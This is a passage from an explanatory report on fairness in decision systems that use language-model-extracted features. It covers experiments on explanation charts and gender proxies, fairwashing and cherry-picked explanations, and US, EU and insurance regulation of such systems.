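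When the profile listed gender, people who saw the chart were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair. When it listed the university, the chart made no significant difference to how fair people thought the model was. In both cases, the chart led people to approve fewer women, so their decisions became less fair and closer to the model's bias.

The participants' comments suggest a reason. Without the chart, people relied on their own opinions of the colleges, but with it, some followed the model instead. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". They seem to have read a negative bar as a fact about the college.

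Participants with the chart were also more accurate. But Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy against outcomes that they had made dependent on gender, so following the biased model raised participants' measured accuracy. A lender that measured accuracy against biased records could wrongly conclude that the charts had improved its decisions.

After the first ten borrowers, the researchers told all participants that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. They also told some of those who saw the borrowers' universities which colleges had mostly female students. Participants who had the chart and both pieces of information became more likely to call the model unfair and approved more women than before. Without the chart, people given the same information noticed the unfairness but did not significantly change their decisions.

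People who had both the chart and the warnings did not make significantly fairer decisions than people who had neither. The warnings seem mainly to have undone the harm the chart had caused, so this result doesn't clearly support combining the two.

The participants were not loan officers, and professionals might react differently. People's decisions were fairer than the model's own in every version of the experiment, so human review still helped. But the proxy for gender here was probably easier to recognise than most. One participant thought that Bryn Mawr was a women's college, yet still didn't know how to find discrimination in the charts. A feature such as "Professionalism: 3" gives reviewers even less sign of a link with gender. Someone would have to measure that link, as an auditor can, before reviewers could be warned about it.

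### Explanations that make an unfair model look fair

A dishonest organisation can mislead people with an explanation on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagined a company that uses an unfair secret model and expects an audit. The company searches for a simple set of rules that mostly agrees with the secret model but looks fairer, and it presents these rules as the explanation. The researchers' search minimises

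$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rules and the secret model give different answers. Unfairness is the demographic parity gap of the rules, and *K* is the number of rules. β and λ set how much fairness and brevity count.

A simpler model can agree with a classifier on nearly every applicant and still understate its gap between groups. The master's programme's classifier shortlists 100 of 500 women and 150 of 500 men, a gap of 10 percentage points. If a simpler model makes the same decisions but also shortlists 25 more women, it agrees with the classifier on 97.5% of applicants, yet its gap is only 5 points.

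A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), used logistic regressions as the misleading explanations. These were less than half as unfair as the models they supposedly explained. They still agreed with those models on more than 92% of people in the Adult income data, 96% in a bank's marketing data, 90% in data on credit card defaults and 81% in data on reoffending. The explanations also worked for people whose data the researchers had not used to build them, so testing them on new cases would not easily reveal the deception. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later work proved that fairwashing remains possible as long as auditors rely on after-the-fact explanations instead of inspecting the model itself.

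A two-stage classifier largely avoids this problem because its regression is the decision rule. An auditor with the real weights and scores can recalculate every decision, which is an advantage over a black box paired with a simple model.

But true explanations can still mislead if the organisation chooses which ones to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concerns statements of the form "you would have succeeded if this had been different", several of which are often true at once. The rejected applicant who scored 3 for clarity, 3 for preparation and 4 for letters would have got a place with one more point for any of them. A programme that suspects a bias in its letter scores could always mention preparation to applicants like her, giving them a true reason without revealing that the letters had mattered.

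### Credit law in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people the right to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Zhong and colleagues quote a 2022 statement by Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, that this right also applies when a company uses "a complex algorithm that it doesn't understand".

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A two-stage classifier can easily meet this standard because its features already have names. The duty applies to the extraction step only indirectly. If a feature named "financial responsibility" really measures dialect, an applicant could argue that the name is inaccurate, but she would need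 evidence about the extractor that the notice doesn't include.

The legal theory of *disparate impact* makes an organisation liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, unless it can justify the practice. A claim can start from the gap in approvals, so nobody needs to show at the outset whether the extractor, the labels or the weights caused it.

This route has narrowed sharply for credit. In April 2026 the CFPB (2026) published a rule that amends Regulation B on three subjects, including disparate impact but not the reasons for refusals. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and expressly states that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The agency had already told Congress that it was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.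 An extractor that underrates a group without anyone intending it will rarely produce such evidence. In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The rule faces challenges in court. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, describes a lawsuit in the District of Columbia that asks the court to strike the rule down. NCLC represents plaintiffs who filed a second case in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

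Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact, because they are still liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. It also recommends checking for proxy discrimination, which a rubric scored by a language model could easily introduce. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, but the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The same objection could apply to any correction that uses an applicant's race to offset the extractor's errors.

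### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers the extraction step more directly. It treats AI systems as *high-risk* when organisations use them for purposes including university admissions, hiring, judging people's creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance.

A simple last stage should not take the whole system outside the Act. Guidelines from the European Commission exclude some systems built on long-established methods such as logistic regression, on the grounds that they don't go beyond "basic data processing", but a language model that rates essays clearly does.

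A company that sells only the extraction step might claim another exemption, for systems that perform a preparatory task. Burning Cost describes the status of features prepared by a language model as an open legal question. But the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and rating an applicant's professionalism probably counts as profiling.

For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers to examine their training data for possible biases. It also requires them to manage data preparation, including labelling and enrichment, which seems to cover features that a language model adds to past applications. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that an early draft required data to be free of errors, while the final text requires this only "to the best extent possible". Other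 articles require accuracy and human oversight of the working system, which includes its extractor.

People affected by certain high-risk decisions can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A programme might answer with "clarity of writing: 3" without explaining where the 3 came from, as can happen under American credit law.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of these duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as admissions, hiring and credit. Organisations should check the amended timetable before relying on the original date.

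### European insurance guidance

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) comes closest to describing a two-stage classifier in its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), which explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. The Opinion leaves out uses the AI Act treats as high-risk, so it covers car insurance but not the pricing of life and health insurance. It creates no new requirements, and the duties it describes grow with the risk to customers.

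The insurer is responsible for the systems it uses, even if another company developed them. If a supplier won't reveal how its model works, the insurer should compensate, for example through contract terms, outside audits or its own tests. It should also make reasonable efforts to remove unlawful proxies. The opinion cites the Commission's example of engine size, which car insurers may use although men drive more powerful cars on average. They may not use a driver's height or weight. A "sporty driving" score from a language model could resemble either the permitted factor or the prohibited ones, and the insurer can't tell which without finding out what the score measures.

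An annex to the opinion suggests records for higher-risk systems, including how the insurer built each engineered feature and what it intended the feature to do. The annex describes these examples as illustrative, not prescriptive. Burning Cost treats them as a requirement and concludes that insurers must record the language model's version, the prompt, and the checks they made on its output. Keeping these records is sensible even if the annex doesn't require it, because without them nobody can reproduce the scores later.

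The opinion also accepts that insurers may be unable to explain fully how some systems process text. In such cases it recommends safeguards such as better data governance and human oversight. The concession is realistic, but Goyal and colleagues' experiment suggests that overseers who see only the final model's explanation may miss a proxy.

### Who can act?

The company that develops the extractor knows how it trained the model and can retrain it, but it usually doesn't know the rubric, the applicants or the past decisions. The organisation that deploys the extractor knows all three, but it can't inspect the internal vectors or change how the model processes a dialect if the model is closed.

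Raman and colleagues argue against requiring developers of general-purpose models to remove all bias, because fairness depends on the use and the same ability can be harmful in one setting and useful in another. For example, a model that avoids all racist language might fail to find old property deeds that barred people from living somewhere because of their race. They also argue that researchers don't yet understand well enough how a model's biases pass into later systems. They would instead have developers fund research on this and disclose which organisations use their models and for what.

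Their argument is convincing for biases that depend on a particular rubric or set of labels, but weaker for a general tendency to underrate writers of a dialect. A developer can measure that tendency before release by having the model score matched texts, and a single improvement could help thousands of deployers.

Raman and colleagues want deployers to test their systems before and after release, on both real and artificial data, and with outside testers as well as their own staff. To compare groups, deployers also need to know who belongs to which group. Collecting this information can endanger some people, such as non-citizens, so Raman and colleagues recommend storing it separately and limiting access.

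When someone finds a gap, the developer can blame the reviewers' past decisions and the programme can blame the extractor. In the earlier invented audit, human readers' scores showed that 0.26 of the 0.37 gap in log-odds came from the extractor's errors. Only the programme could easily have run that test, because it had the applications. But to fix the cause, it would have to get the developer's help, switch to another extractor or stop using the feature.

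Some harms become visible only when different deployers' decisions are compared. Suppose an applicant applies to ten programmes, and the human readers at each have an independent 20% chance of underrating her essay. The chance that all ten underrate it is about one in ten million. If all ten programmes instead use the same extractor with the same rubric, and it has a 20% chance of underrating her, the chance of ten low scores is close to 20%. Each programme would see only one ordinary rejection. Finding the pattern requires knowing which programmes share an extractor. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers who don't want to publish that information could disclose it to regulators.
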